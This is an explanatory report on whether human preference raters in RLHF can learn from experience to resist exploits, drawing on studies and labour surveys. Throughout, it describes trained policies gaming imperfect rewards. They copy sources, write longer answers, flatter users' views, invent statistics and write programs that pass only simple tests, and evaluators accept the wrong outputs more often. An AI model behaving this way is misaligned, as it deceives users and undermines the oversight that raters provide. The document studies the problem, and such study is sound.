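# Whether preference raters see exploits often enough to learn to resist them

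## What preference raters do and what learning from experience requires

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgments of the models' outputs. Developers use it to turn a language model that can only continue a text into an assistant that follows instructions. Preference raters, who are usually paid, do much of the judging. They compare AI outputs and record which is better, for use in training or evaluation. To apply RLHF to its GPT-3 language model, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI, according to Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*.

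RLHF rewards the answers raters approve, which are not always good. An answer can win because it sounds confident or because the rater has no time to check it, and training will then produce more answers like it. Raters might learn to resist such answers, since people who often fall for the same trick, and find out each time, usually stop falling for it. Whether raters are in that position depends on the details of their work and on what learning from experience requires.

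### How comparisons train a model

Ouyang and colleagues built InstructGPT in three steps. First, contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, some their own and some from users of OpenAI's API, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The resulting model then generated several outputs for the same prompt, and a contractor ranked them from best to worst. Finally, the team used the rankings to improve the model further, without having a person judge each new output.

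Preference raters do most of their work in the ranking step. A comparison is one judgment by one rater between two or more outputs for the same prompt. InstructGPT's contractors ranked between four and nine outputs at once. Ranking four outputs produces six pairs and ranking nine produces 36, so a dataset can hold many more pairs than judgments. Most of the prompts in this step came from API users. The contractors had to guess what the user wanted, and the team told them to skip a prompt when its meaning was very unclear.

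From these pairs the team trained a reward model, a model that predicts which output raters will prefer. It gives every output a single number, r, and the gap between two numbers fixes the predicted chance that a rater picks one over the other:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

When two responses, A and B, have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 50%. A gap of 1 in favour of A raises it to about 73%, and a gap of 2 to about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make raters' actual choices as likely as possible. The formula accounts for truth and usefulness only to the extent that raters' choices track them.

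The policy is the language model that developers then train to score highly on the reward model. It writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm shifts the policy towards answers that score well. InstructGPT's designers subtracted a penalty from the score, so that the policy would not stray too far from the model they started with:

r(y) − β × log(π(y) / π₀(y))

Here π(y) is the probability that the policy gives answer y, π₀(y) is the probability under the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The team used about 31,000 prompts for this step and collected no human labels on them. Developers can repeat the cycle by gathering comparisons on the newest policy's outputs and fitting a new reward model, but most of InstructGPT's comparisons came from models that had not yet gone through this optimisation. Some developers now skip the separate reward model and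 train the policy directly on people's feedback. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes this practice as newly popular for language models.

### What counts as an exploit

An exploit is a feature of an output that raises raters' approval without improving the quality they are supposed to judge. Kaufmann and colleagues trace the general problem to signals that usually accompany the real goal but have no value in themselves. A confident tone is a plausible example. People who know a subject well often talk about it without hedging, so a confident answer is some evidence that its author knows the subject, but it stops being evidence once training can produce the tone without the knowledge.

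*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities: the quality the developer wants, the rating a person gives under time pressure, and the score from the reward model that stands in for the person. Sometimes only the reward model goes wrong. In one of the paper's examples, a summarising model trained on an automatic word-overlap score earned high scores with barely readable summaries that any reader would have rejected. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, explains that a reward model's good average accuracy offers little protection here because optimisation moves the policy towards outputs that were rare or absent among the original comparisons, and concentrates on those the reward model overrates.

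Raters need no new skill to help correct a reward model that gives high scores to strange outputs. Once developers show them these outputs, they will reject them as any reader would, and a reward model fitted to the new choices will score such outputs lower. Developers can also penalise outputs whose reward estimates are unreliable. Neither remedy does much when the feature that raises the score also fools people. Raters then repeat their mistake in new comparisons, and the reward estimate looks reliable because it rests on many consistent choices. Wen and colleagues point out that such exploits should be harder for training to find, since the policy gets its signal from the reward model and never directly from people. But a reward model that learned from raters will tend to share their weaknesses, so a feature that raises its score has a fair chance of fooling them too.

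Raters never see some exploits. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), another survey, sorts exploits by where they act, from exploiting surface features such as length to tampering with the tests and logs that record whether a task succeeded. A rater who sees only the final text cannot learn to spot a rewritten test.

### One comparison, from the screen to the model

In an invented example, a user asks whether cooked rice left on the counter overnight is safe to eat after reheating. One output says yes, because heating the rice until it steams kills the bacteria, and suggests adding a spoonful of water to keep it moist. The other says the user should probably throw the rice away, because some bacteria that grow on cooked rice can leave a toxin that survives reheating, though many people eat such rice without harm. The hedged answer is correct, because *Bacillus cereus*, a common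 bacterium in rice, can produce a toxin that ordinary cooking does not destroy.

The rater knows that heat kills bacteria but does not know about the toxin. The first answer is direct and gives a reason she recognises, while the second is full of "probably" and "some". She has a few minutes and other tasks waiting, and she picks the first. *HARVE* (2026), a paper on making reward models more robust, includes similar cases in its taxonomy, among them fluent answers that are factually wrong and legal answers that omit necessary caveats.

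The dataset records her choice as a prompt, a preferred output and a rejected one, but it doesn't record her reason. If seven in ten raters would choose as she did, a reward model that fits their choices will score the confident answer higher by log(7/3), or about 0.85. Part of that gap may come from rewarding the particular claim about rice. If raters also prefer confident answers to questions about tax and medicines, part of it will come from rewarding the absence of hedging, which the preferred answers have in common.

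Suppose the starting model gives the confident wrong answer one time in five and the hedged correct one the other four. The policy that maximises the penalised score above multiplies the starting odds between the two answers by exp(gap / β). With β at 0.2, the multiplier is about 69, so the odds of the wrong answer rise from 1:4 to about 17:1, and the policy tells roughly 95% of users that the rice is safe. With a stronger penalty, β at 1, it tells 37% of them. In both cases, a moderate leaning among raters has made the wrong answer more common than it was in the starting model.

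By the same arithmetic, optimising the policy can give raters fewer chances to learn to resist an exploit. An encounter is a comparison in which an exploit is present and could change the rater's choice. If two outputs come independently from the starting model, one is right and the other wrong in 32% of pairs. If they come from the optimised policy, that happens in about 10% of pairs, and in nearly all the rest both outputs make the same false claim. The rater can hardly choose wrongly between two outputs that make the same false claim, and has little chance to notice the problem. If the policy uses the exploit in every output, comparing its outputs no longer produces encounters of this kind.

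### When experience produces skill

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting the errors of intuition, while his fellow psychologist Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions quickly without weighing alternatives. In their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they found that they mostly agreed about expert judgment. They adopt the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon's account of skilled intuition as recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings back something the expert has stored in memory. For example, nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could pick out infants with dangerous infections before the blood tests came back positive, but could not at first explain how.

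Such skill requires an environment where cues are correlated with outcomes. Kahneman and Klein would trust a fire commander's feeling that a floor is unsafe over a trader's feeling that a share will rise, because burning buildings provide such cues and stock prices provide almost none. The cues can be imperfect. Poker players improve despite a great deal of luck because some bets are reliably better than others. For a rater, a usable cue might be an unqualified claim about safety on a subject where she would expect exceptions. If convincing wrong answers look exactly like convincing right ones, she has no such cue and can tell them apart only by looking things up.

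People must also have the chance to learn the cues, through prolonged practice and feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". The amount of practice needed varies widely. Kahneman and Klein cite an estimate of 10,000 hours for chess masters, but note that a child learns to tell dogs from cats without thousands of examples. Exposure alone does not guarantee skill. Baseball scouts watched many players and still gave too much weight to their looks.

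According to the paper, expertise tends to be uneven. An auditor may be good with accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. A rater might likewise become quick at catching answers that ignore an instruction but remain unable to spot a well-written falsehood. Confidence is also a poor guide to accuracy, according to the paper, because people do not usually know where their intuitions come from. A rater who has just chosen the wrong answer about the rice therefore has no inner signal that she should recheck it.

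In *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition?* (2002), Robin Hogarth, another psychologist of judgment, distinguished kind learning environments, where people get accurate and timely feedback, from wicked ones, where feedback is missing or misleading and people can grow confident in wrong responses. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) retells Hogarth's best-known example, an early twentieth-century New York physician known for diagnosing typhoid before the symptoms were plain. He examined patients' tongues by touch, and his predictions kept coming true because his hands were carrying the disease from patient to patient.

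Preference rating could become a wicked learning environment in several ways. The simplest is that raters get no feedback. As Hogarth observes, taking one action can keep a person from learning what the other would have led to. A rater may not even see the outcome of the action she took, since she doesn't see what happens to people who eat the rice. Feedback could also mislead, much as the physician's did. If a platform scored raters against the majority, and the majority had been fooled by the confident answer, a rater who knew about the toxin would get a warning while those who were fooled would get good marks.

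The 2015 paper separates the setting where people learn from the setting where they apply what they have learned. A personnel manager who has seen a hiring test work well on past applicants will misjudge new ones if the pool has changed without his knowledge. Raters may face a similar problem when they receive accurate corrections on one model's outputs and then judge a newer model with different tendencies. Hogarth and colleagues allow that a changing environment can still be kind if people can infer the pattern of change, as they can with the seasons. Successive versions of a policy may not change in any pattern that a rater could infer.

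### The chain of conditions

An adapted rater is one who has learned to resist a given exploit. Seven things must happen for raters to adapt through experience on the job and for their skill to affect the model.

1. The rater stays. Her tenure, the time she keeps doing this work for one platform or project, has to be long enough for a pattern to show itself.
2. She judges many comparisons in that time.
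3. Enough of those comparisons are encounters with the same exploit. Ten different tricks met once each may teach her nothing about any of them.
4. She hears about her mistakes. A corrected encounter is one after which the rater learns that her choice was wrong, whether from a reviewer or from a gold question, a test item with an answer fixed in advance that the platform mixes into ordinary work.
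5. She learns the right thing from the corrections. It is not enough to remember the fact about rice; she has to become warier of unsupported assurance in general, and without turning against confident answers that are correct.
6. She keeps the skill through long shifts, breaks and changes of model.
7. Her better choices enter the training data in sufficient weight to change what the reward model predicts.

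The first four conditions multiply. The number of corrected encounters a rater can expect is her weeks in the work, times comparisons per week, times the share of comparisons in which she encounters the exploit, times the share of those encounters that somebody corrects. With invented figures of 10 weeks, 200 comparisons a week, one encounter in 50 comparisons and one correction in 10 encounters, she can expect four corrected encounters in 2,000 comparisons. If the platform corrected nothing, she would get none, however long she stayed.

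Raters can also resist exploits they haven't learned about from experience. Some already know about an exploit when they start. Developers can warn the others in writing, and Ouyang and colleagues gave their contractors detailed instructions, an onboarding process and a shared chat room for questions. But such instructions only cover exploits the developer has already noticed. To resist any others, raters have to rely on what they already know and what they learn on the job.

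The last condition also depends on timing. A rater who learns to recognize an exploit in her eighth week has already made seven weeks of choices that favour it, and those choices stay in the dataset unless someone removes them. The reward model also learns from her colleagues, some of whom may be new to the job.

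## How trained outputs win approval they do not deserve

An early attempt to train a language model on paid raters' judgments produced an exploit that its designers did not notice in time. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained OpenAI's GPT-2 to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. Labelers working through Scale AI read a text with four candidate summaries and picked the best. After 60,000 such choices for each kind of text, the model mostly copied, taking whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles.

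The team called these models "smart copiers" because they varied what they copied. The policy repeated a post's first three words in 28% of its Reddit summaries, but almost never when the post opened with a greeting such as "hi". GPT-2 already skipped greetings before this training, so the labelers' choices may have taught the policy little more than to copy.

A majority of three labelers preferred the policy's copied summary to one written by a person for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles. Taking the first three sentences of the text, which requires no training, did about as well. Labelers preferred those sentences to the human-written summary for 97% of posts and 89% of articles, and to the trained policy's summary for 55% and 60%.

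Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations for why labelers preferred copied summaries. First, copying is an easy way to be accurate. The instructions told labelers to mark down information that wasn't in the source, but didn't ask them to mark down copying. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind, they judged 26 of the policy's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries accurate, compared with 6 of 30 in each case for the untrained model. But accuracy alone doesn't easily explain why labelers so strongly preferred copies to summaries that people had written. Second, some labelers may have used copying as a quick check, since someone who finds a sentence word for word in the source knows it is accurate without having to think about what it means. The researchers inferred this from the results and did not watch the labelers work.

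Copying is only partly an exploit, since accuracy was one of the qualities the labelers had to judge. The undeserved approval is whatever copying won beyond what its accuracy merited. The team also wanted summaries that condensed a text in new words. It failed to notice that labelers were rewarding something else, partly because it collected judgments continuously while the policy was changing. Nobody told the labelers about this mismatch, so the study provides no evidence on whether they would have stopped rewarding copying.

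### Length, tone and agreement

Studies of more open-ended answers found other features that win approval. Prasann Singhal and colleagues studied a policy trained against a reward model built from upvotes on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Wen and colleagues report that the policy learned to write long answers of reduced quality. They also cite Tom Hosking and colleagues' finding that people approve flawed answers that sound assertive, and Mrinank Sharma and colleagues' finding that people approve flawed answers that are sycophantic, meaning they tell users what they already believe. All three papers date from 2023, and models have changed a great deal since.

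The largest recent dataset comes from compar:IA, a French government site where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed about 137,000 French-language votes. They estimated how strongly each feature of an answer's presentation was associated with winning, controlling for the other features and for which model wrote the answer. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 11% better odds of winning, which would turn an even contest into about 53 to 47. Greater length was associated with about 8% better odds, and more varied vocabulary, which a voter can notice only by reading, with about 17%.

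These voters are volunteers judging answers to their own questions, so they may behave differently from preference raters. The associations also don't show that voters made mistakes. As Zilinskas and colleagues point out, a longer answer may be more complete. When they adjusted the site's ranking for presentation, 36 of 116 models moved by ten places or more, but the adjusted ranking was no better at predicting how the models performed on outside tests.

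Other evidence suggests that the preference for length is real, modest and dependent on the task. According to work cited in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), a language model instructed to prefer longer answers reproduces about 57% of human choices on Chatbot Arena, a similar voting site, compared with about 50% for random picks. In the data behind *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), the preferred answers averaged 956 characters and the rejected ones 940. In *SocialArena* (2026), a test of social skills in role play, winners were longer than losers in 51% of comparisons, close to chance. The outputs there were short, and the annotators followed detailed criteria and had to justify every choice. Any of these conditions could have removed the bias, and the study did not separate their effects.

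Length can also be a good guide to quality. *JudgmentBench* (2026) compared outputs generated at several levels of quality, and the better output in a pair was also the longer one 99% of the time. Human judges picked the better output in only 67% of comparisons, so always choosing the longer one would have been far more accurate. Research cited in *Reward Bias Substitution* found that two methods of training a reward model to ignore length lowered its overall accuracy and more than doubled its failures on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response.

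The recent evidence on assertive tone is thinner. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French site and its data, warns that voters may favour longer, more confident answers over concise or cautious ones that contain similar information, but it does not report a measured effect. The warning is plausible, but the claim that raters still overrate a confident tone rests mainly on the older studies.

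Sharma and colleagues analysed existing preference data and found that people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's views. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises this result as evidence that human judgments contribute to sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) complicates the finding with tests on three datasets, where preferred answers were more validating on average, but the effect was small and often largest where agreeing with the user was appropriate. People often chose the more validating answer in Chatbot Arena and in HH-RLHF, an older set of comparisons, but often chose against it in Community Alignment, a less uniform pattern than a general human weakness for flattery would have produced.

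Even a small preference can matter once training amplifies it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that whether training makes a model agree with users more or less often depends on the covariance, among the starting model's answers, between agreeing with the user and scoring well on the reward model.

Suppose raters prefer the answer that agrees with the user 55% of the time, and 30% of the starting model's answers agree. With β at 0.2, as in the rice example, the share that agree rises to 54%. No single rater would notice a 55 to 45 lean in her own choices, and most of those choices may be reasonable. If the users in the comparisons were usually right, the raters had good reason to reward agreement, but the reward model could still learn to score agreement highly when the user is wrong.

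### Judges who were paid to be right

Preferences for length or agreement are hard to call mistakes because open-ended questions often have no fixed answer. Wen and colleagues avoided this problem by using tasks where they could check every output. In the first task, a policy read a story or article, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). In the second task, the policy wrote a program to solve a problem, and the benchmark's tests, 34 per problem on average, determined whether the program was correct.

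The team trained policies in three setups. For the reading task, one reward model was trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and another on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, the policy earned a reward when its program passed the two simplest tests. This rule was meant to imitate human evaluators, who in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided complicated inputs. The rule agreed with human verdicts (correlation 0.59) almost as well as two people agreed with each other (0.63).

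For the reading task, the researchers hired 45 people through Upwork, had each judge ten practice arguments and kept 35, mostly teachers, writers, editors or college students. They dropped people with very low accuracy, especially those who blindly agreed with the model. For the programming task, they hired 20 people, mainly students of computer science or electronic engineering, gave each ten practice programs and kept ten. Readers had three minutes per item and could see the passage, while programmers had ten minutes and could run their own tests.

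Evaluators earned more for correct judgments. Readers earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for a wrong one. Programmers who were fully confident in a judgment earned $9 if it was correct and $1 if it was wrong. Evaluators did not know whether an output came from the policy before or after RLHF, and none of them saw the same question twice.

RLHF barely improved the policies' correctness, but approval of their outputs rose by 6 to 14 percentage points. The table shows the evaluators' false positive rate (the share of wrong outputs they accepted as correct) and their overall error rate.

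| Setup | False positive rate before RLHF | False positive rate after RLHF | Overall error before RLHF | Overall error after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model from judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, reward model from Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

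Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rates only on questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so the increase does not come from a change in which questions it failed. It also does not come from evaluators spending less time. Readers used their full three minutes on both kinds of output, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs, 558 seconds against 540. Depending on the setup, 71% to 90% of evaluators made more errors on the trained policy's outputs. The programming result is the weakest statistically, since it rests on ten people and has a p-value of 0.049, against 0.003 for each reading setup.

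The evaluators' written comments help explain why they accepted the errors. Before RLHF, a policy arguing for a wrong answer sometimes defended one option and then the other. After RLHF, its arguments were consistent and it invented more convincing evidence. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer because the argument offered statistics, which the policy had made up. The policy's wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote before RLHF, but often passed all three to five afterward. The programs also became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their tests. One program written after RLHF passed every test its evaluator tried but only 27% of the benchmark's tests.

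When the researchers instead rewarded policies for actual correctness, the false positive rate rose much less. This comparison used 160 of the original 250 questions. It suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than optimisation in general, made wrong outputs more persuasive.

The evaluators resemble preference raters in some ways, but they had passed a screening, and they judged single outputs for correctness instead of choosing between two. They also made few judgments. In each setup, two versions of the policy answered 250 questions, producing 500 outputs. If one person judged each output, a reader made about 14 judgments per setup and a programmer about 50. At three minutes for each of 1,000 reading judgments and about nine for each of 500 programming judgments, the work would take roughly 125 hours, which is consistent with the total of 150 that Wen and colleagues report.

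Half of those outputs came from the trained policy, and roughly half of its outputs were wrong. Each reader therefore saw perhaps three or four of its persuasive wrong arguments in each setup, and each programmer saw about a dozen of its wrong programs. Wen and colleagues tracked evaluators' progress during practice to decide whom to keep, but they do not report accuracy by trial order. They also do not describe telling evaluators in the main study whether each judgment was right. Their results show that people were fooled during their first few encounters, but cannot show whether those people were learning.

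### The dispute over how the policies learned to persuade

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), argue that faults in the training setup produced much of the effect. They found in the released code that the policy received only the first 482 tokens of each passage during training, about a tenth of the average length. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check whether the shortened passages contained enough information to answer the questions, and it classified 86% to 89% of them as insufficient. The reward model received none of the passage, only the question, the two possible answers and the argument it was scoring.

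In those conditions the policy usually could not work out the right answer, and the reward model could not recognise it, so the policy could only learn how to sound right. When Chandna and colleagues ran the original code, the trained policy chose the same letter, either A or B, for about 98% of its answers and made up support for its choice.

The critics then reran the training for the setup with the Chatbot Arena reward model. They gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, had the policy reason before answering, and rewrote the reward model's prompt. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed around 50% in the original experiment.

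The missing text cannot be the whole cause of the fall in accuracy, although Chandna and colleagues write that the fall was "entirely due" to it. When they shortened the passages again but kept the new model and prompts, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so something about the new model or prompts also prevented the fall. They did not test which, and they take the result as a sign that the original finding was fragile.

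The critics also did not repeat the study's human evaluation. A policy with 72% accuracy still answers more than a quarter of the questions wrong, and nobody has measured how often people would accept those answers. In the programming task, the original study's code cut off the problem description in about a third of cases and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. But the critics write that they would be somewhat surprised if these problems accounted for most of the effect on that task.

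Wen and colleagues replied in the forum version of the critique that they had built flaws into the reward models on purpose, as part of a small-scale model of the problem, but had not intended the policies to deceive people. They defend the shortened passages as common in popular training software and a constraint that companies with less computing power may still face. They say they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who cannot check a long text in limited time.

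That last argument has some force, because reading 5,000 tokens (around 3,700 words) in three minutes would require more than 1,200 words a minute, several times an ordinary reading speed. But the evaluators could at least search the text for a quoted sentence, which the reward model could not do because it did not have the text. The published paper also described its setup as standard practice and, according to the critics, did not mention these limits. The percentages in the table are therefore poor estimates of how much ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead.

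The measurements of people are more reliable, because they don't depend on how the policies became persuasive. Screened, motivated evaluators accepted wrong outputs much more often after the policies had been trained on rewards that did not distinguish right outputs from wrong ones. Developers' reward signals can have the same flaw, for instance when raters compare answers on subjects they know little about. How often this happens in commercial training is unknown. These outputs fool capable people the first time they see them and may lack the cues people rely on, such as self-contradiction, and both matter for a rater's chances of learning.

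### Which exploits a single warning would expose

None of these studies warned evaluators about a particular exploit and then measured whether they resisted it, so we can only infer the effect of a warning from how each exploit works. That effect depends on whether a warned rater could see the feature the exploit uses and tell that it was misleading her in that case.

Copying is probably the easiest exploit to resist. A labeler who knows that the developer wants fresh wording can compare the summary with the source, or a program could do it for her. She then needs only a rule for weighing an accurate copy against a reworded summary with a small error. Some of the 2019 labelers may already have been comparing summaries with the source, though to reward copying.

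Length and bold text are just as visible, but their effect on quality varies. A rater who has been warned about length can stop counting it in an answer's favour, but she still has to read the answer to learn whether the extra paragraphs are useful. If she takes the warning too far, she will reject thorough answers to questions that need them.

Raters can easily notice when an answer agrees with an opinion the user has stated, and they can usually notice an assertive tone. To judge whether the agreement or the tone is justified, they need to know whether the answer is right. A warning about confident answers might have led the rater in the rice example to look the matter up, if she had the time, but she could not have identified the correct answer from the warning alone.

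Invented evidence is harder to notice but easier to judge, because a made-up quotation looks like a real one until someone searches the passage for it. A rater who had been warned would know to do this search, but would have to do it every time. Open-ended questions make checking harder because the source may be anywhere. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) says that an answer that looks sourced can be told apart from one that is sourced "only when someone checks", and that preference collection skips this laborious step. A single lesson may be enough to teach raters to check, but the time allowed per task decides whether they do.

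Evaluators who have been warned that some programs pass only easy tests can try large numbers, empty inputs and other awkward cases, and should catch more errors than they would with two or three simple tests. But each problem has its own awkward cases, and evaluators need programming skill as well as a warning to find them.

Subtle errors of reasoning are the hardest to catch because no surface feature marks them. In Wen and colleagues' study, evaluators often caught the untrained policy's errors because its arguments wandered or made plainly false causal claims. The trained policy showed these flaws less often but was wrong about as often. A rater who had learned to look for wandering arguments would find fewer of them in the trained policy's outputs, and might take their absence as a reason to trust the answer.

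## How long raters stay in the work

A rater can learn to resist an exploit only while she is still judging outputs that contain it, and how long she does so depends largely on who hires her. *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) explains that AI developers get much of their data work from other firms. It cites SOMO, a Dutch research centre that studies multinational companies, which counted almost 500 companies collecting and labelling data for AI. Workers at these companies compare outputs, but they also draw boxes around objects in images, transcribe speech and write example answers, and most figures on the workforce count all of these workers together.

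### Who hires raters and on what terms

Freelance platforms such as Scale AI's Outlier sign people up as independent contractors and pay them by the task. Scale AI's *Beyond the Algorithm* (2025) says the "short-term, project-based structure" of Outlier's tasks gives contributors control over their hours. That structure also means a rater can have an account but no work. Mindrift, another platform, advertised more than 5,770 jobs between mid-March and mid-July 2025. The Pulitzer Center (2025) reported that many Mindrift workers waited weeks or months for tasks after signing up.

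Outsourcing firms such as GlobalLogic and Telus hire people to do work for developers. GlobalLogic has rated AI answers for Google. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey by the Google workers' union AWU-CWA and the campaign group TechEquity, reports that the firm employs some raters directly and others through at least seven staffing firms. These raters tend to have steadier hours than freelancers, but their jobs depend on the client's contract. One recalled a meeting where a manager told raters to work faster or lose their jobs, because the firm had not yet won the project.

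Expert marketplaces recruit people with particular qualifications for a developer's project, usually as hourly contractors. Mercor, which has supplied reviewers for OpenAI, is the best known. A few developers also hire raters themselves. Elon Musk's company xAI, for example, has employed "AI tutors" to train its chatbot Grok. Raters hired directly don't face the risk that an outsourcing firm will lose a client, but they can still be affected if the developer changes its plans.

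Under any of these arrangements, a rater can lose work for falling below a quality threshold. In the union survey, 31% of respondents said they had been suspended, and 88% of those received no pay during the suspension. Some firms automatically suspend workers who miss a target until they pass another test. One GlobalLogic worker reported a required accuracy of 97%. Only 14% of respondents found their employer's targets completely clear. A former Outlier worker was suspended for three months before a manager restored the account, and concluded that an automatic flag was the only reason for the suspension.

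Rules that remove raters who fail test items could, in principle, make a pool of raters better at resisting an exploit even if no individual rater learned anything. But the test items would have to contain the exploit, so someone at the firm would already have to know about it.

Firms also remove raters for reasons that have little to do with how well they spot exploits. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported that several OpenAI contractors had been fired for using AI to do their work. According to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, which summarises the same investigation, an internal document said that some projects had more than 10,000 contractors, and one worker said that people lose their places "all the time" for using AI.

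### What surveys have measured

No published survey gives the tenure of preference raters as a group on a platform or project. The closest figure comes from AWU-CWA and TechEquity, who surveyed 160 data workers in the United States between April and July 2025. Respondents had spent a median of one year with their current employer, and 21% had spent more than three years there.

The sample was not random. The organisers tested the questions on union members, then shared the survey on social media and through worker networks, so people who had quit after a fortnight were unlikely to see it. The respondents included writers, content moderators and search quality raters, who compare two sets of search results. About four in five were employees, so the figure is weak evidence about freelance platforms. Respondents with more than three years' service had started before mid-2022, several months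 before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and probably spent much of that time on work other than comparing chatbot answers.

A median of one year among people still in a job is also not the length of a typical stay. It is too low because their stays are unfinished, and too high because a survey taken at one moment misses most people who leave within weeks. If everyone left at the same constant rate and employers replaced each leaver, the two errors would cancel, and half of new recruits would leave within a year. Only one in eight workers would then have more than three years' service. The survey found about one in five, which suggests that some people stay for years and many leave quickly. In such a workforce, the typical recruit would leave in less than a year. Rapid hiring complicates this, because it raises the share of recent recruits in the survey, who may yet stay for a long time.

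An older estimate for a different kind of worker is similar. In *Demographics and Dynamics of Mechanical Turk Workers* (2018), Difallah, Filatova and Ipeirotis estimated that half of a group of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small online tasks, leaves in 12 to 18 months. They ran a survey on the platform for 28 months and used a method ecologists use to count animals, which estimates a population's size and turnover from how often the same individuals reappear. Newcomers arrived about as fast as others left, so the total stayed roughly stable.

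At a constant rate, a half-life of 12 to 18 months would leave about nine in ten workers on the platform after ten weeks, the period in the earlier invented example. But Mechanical Turk workers could remain on the platform while doing very little, and few of their tasks in those years resembled judging a chatbot's answers. The estimate shows how quickly one online workforce turned over before RLHF became common, and it can't replace a measurement of turnover among preference raters.

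The largest recent survey, Oxford Economics' *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025), covers annotators' age, education, motives and hours, but its published results don't include how long they had been doing the work. It surveyed 914 US annotators in October 2025, all of whom worked through Outlier, Scale AI's platform. Scale AI funded the survey and helped prepare the questions. The researchers emailed a random selection of annotators, which is a better method than posting an open link on social media, but those who replied were volunteers.

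In a usual week, 30% of the Outlier respondents spent less than 10 hours on the work, 24% spent 10 to 19 hours, and only 9% spent 40 or more. Respondents to the union survey reported a median of 29 paid hours a week. Part of the difference is probably that the union surveyed mostly employees, while Outlier's annotators are freelancers who often have other work. Of the Outlier respondents, 23% had a full-time job and 12% a part-time one.

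Oxford Economics also asked annotators what they would do if the work ran out, and 93% said they would look for other ways to earn money. Someone who rates for ten hours a week alongside a job may take more shifts elsewhere for a month and then come back, but someone who depends on the income may leave rating for good after a gap between projects. In the union survey, 66% of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% were paid for time when there were none.

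Yang (2026) interviewed ten data workers in China and Australia for *An AI job boom?* and reports that some companies want to keep experienced workers because newcomers need training and take time to become efficient. Many workers leave anyway because the pay is so low. All ten said they were getting less work over time. Most of them labelled images or audio, so their reasons for leaving may not apply to better-paid preference raters, but employers' reasons for keeping experienced workers probably do.

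### When whole groups leave at once

Since 2025, several firms have let go of hundreds or thousands of people at a time. News reports say how many workers were let go far more often than how long they had worked there, though the age of a team sometimes sets an upper limit on their time there.

GlobalLogic's team of "super raters", many of them with advanced degrees, started with 25 people in 2023 and grew to almost 2,000, according to workers in a newspaper investigation quoted in Casilli's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*. *Over 200 Google AI raters laid off* (Goreja, 2025), citing *Wired*, reports that more than 200 contractors who worked on Google's AI products lost their jobs without warning in August 2025. Any super raters among them had been on the team for less than three years, and most had probably served much less, since nearly all of the team joined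 after the first 25. One dismissed worker, Andrew Lauzon, had joined in March 2024, about 17 months earlier (HR Grapevine, *Google AI contractors fired amid work conditions dispute*, 2025).

xAI cut at least 500 people from its data annotation team in September 2025, according to Business Insider. That was about a third of the team, and Gulf News' *Elon Musk's xAI cuts 500 jobs in Grok shake-up* reports that the membership of the annotators' Slack channel fell from 1,500 to just over 1,000. Musk launched the company in 2023, so no tutor could have worked there for much more than two years. According to The Decoder, staff had to take skills tests just before the cuts, which were supposed to determine their future roles. xAI promised to pay those it dismissed until their contracts ended or until 30 November, but cut off their access to its systems immediately. In a record of their employment,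 those last weeks would count towards tenure, although they could not have judged a single output.

A project can close without ending the rater's relationship with the firm. On 11 November 2025 Mercor told contractors that it was ending a project called Musen because its scope had changed. Shortly afterwards it offered them work on another project, Nova, at $16 an hour instead of $21, according to Ngo (2025), in *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts*. Futurism's *Short Changed* reports that Musen had about 5,000 data labelers at its peak, that the client was Meta, and that Nova was extremely similar. Workers had expected Musen to continue until at least 2026. Raters who accepted the offer may have carried on with nearly the same work, while those who refused lost whatever practice they had gained. Neither article reports how many accepted.

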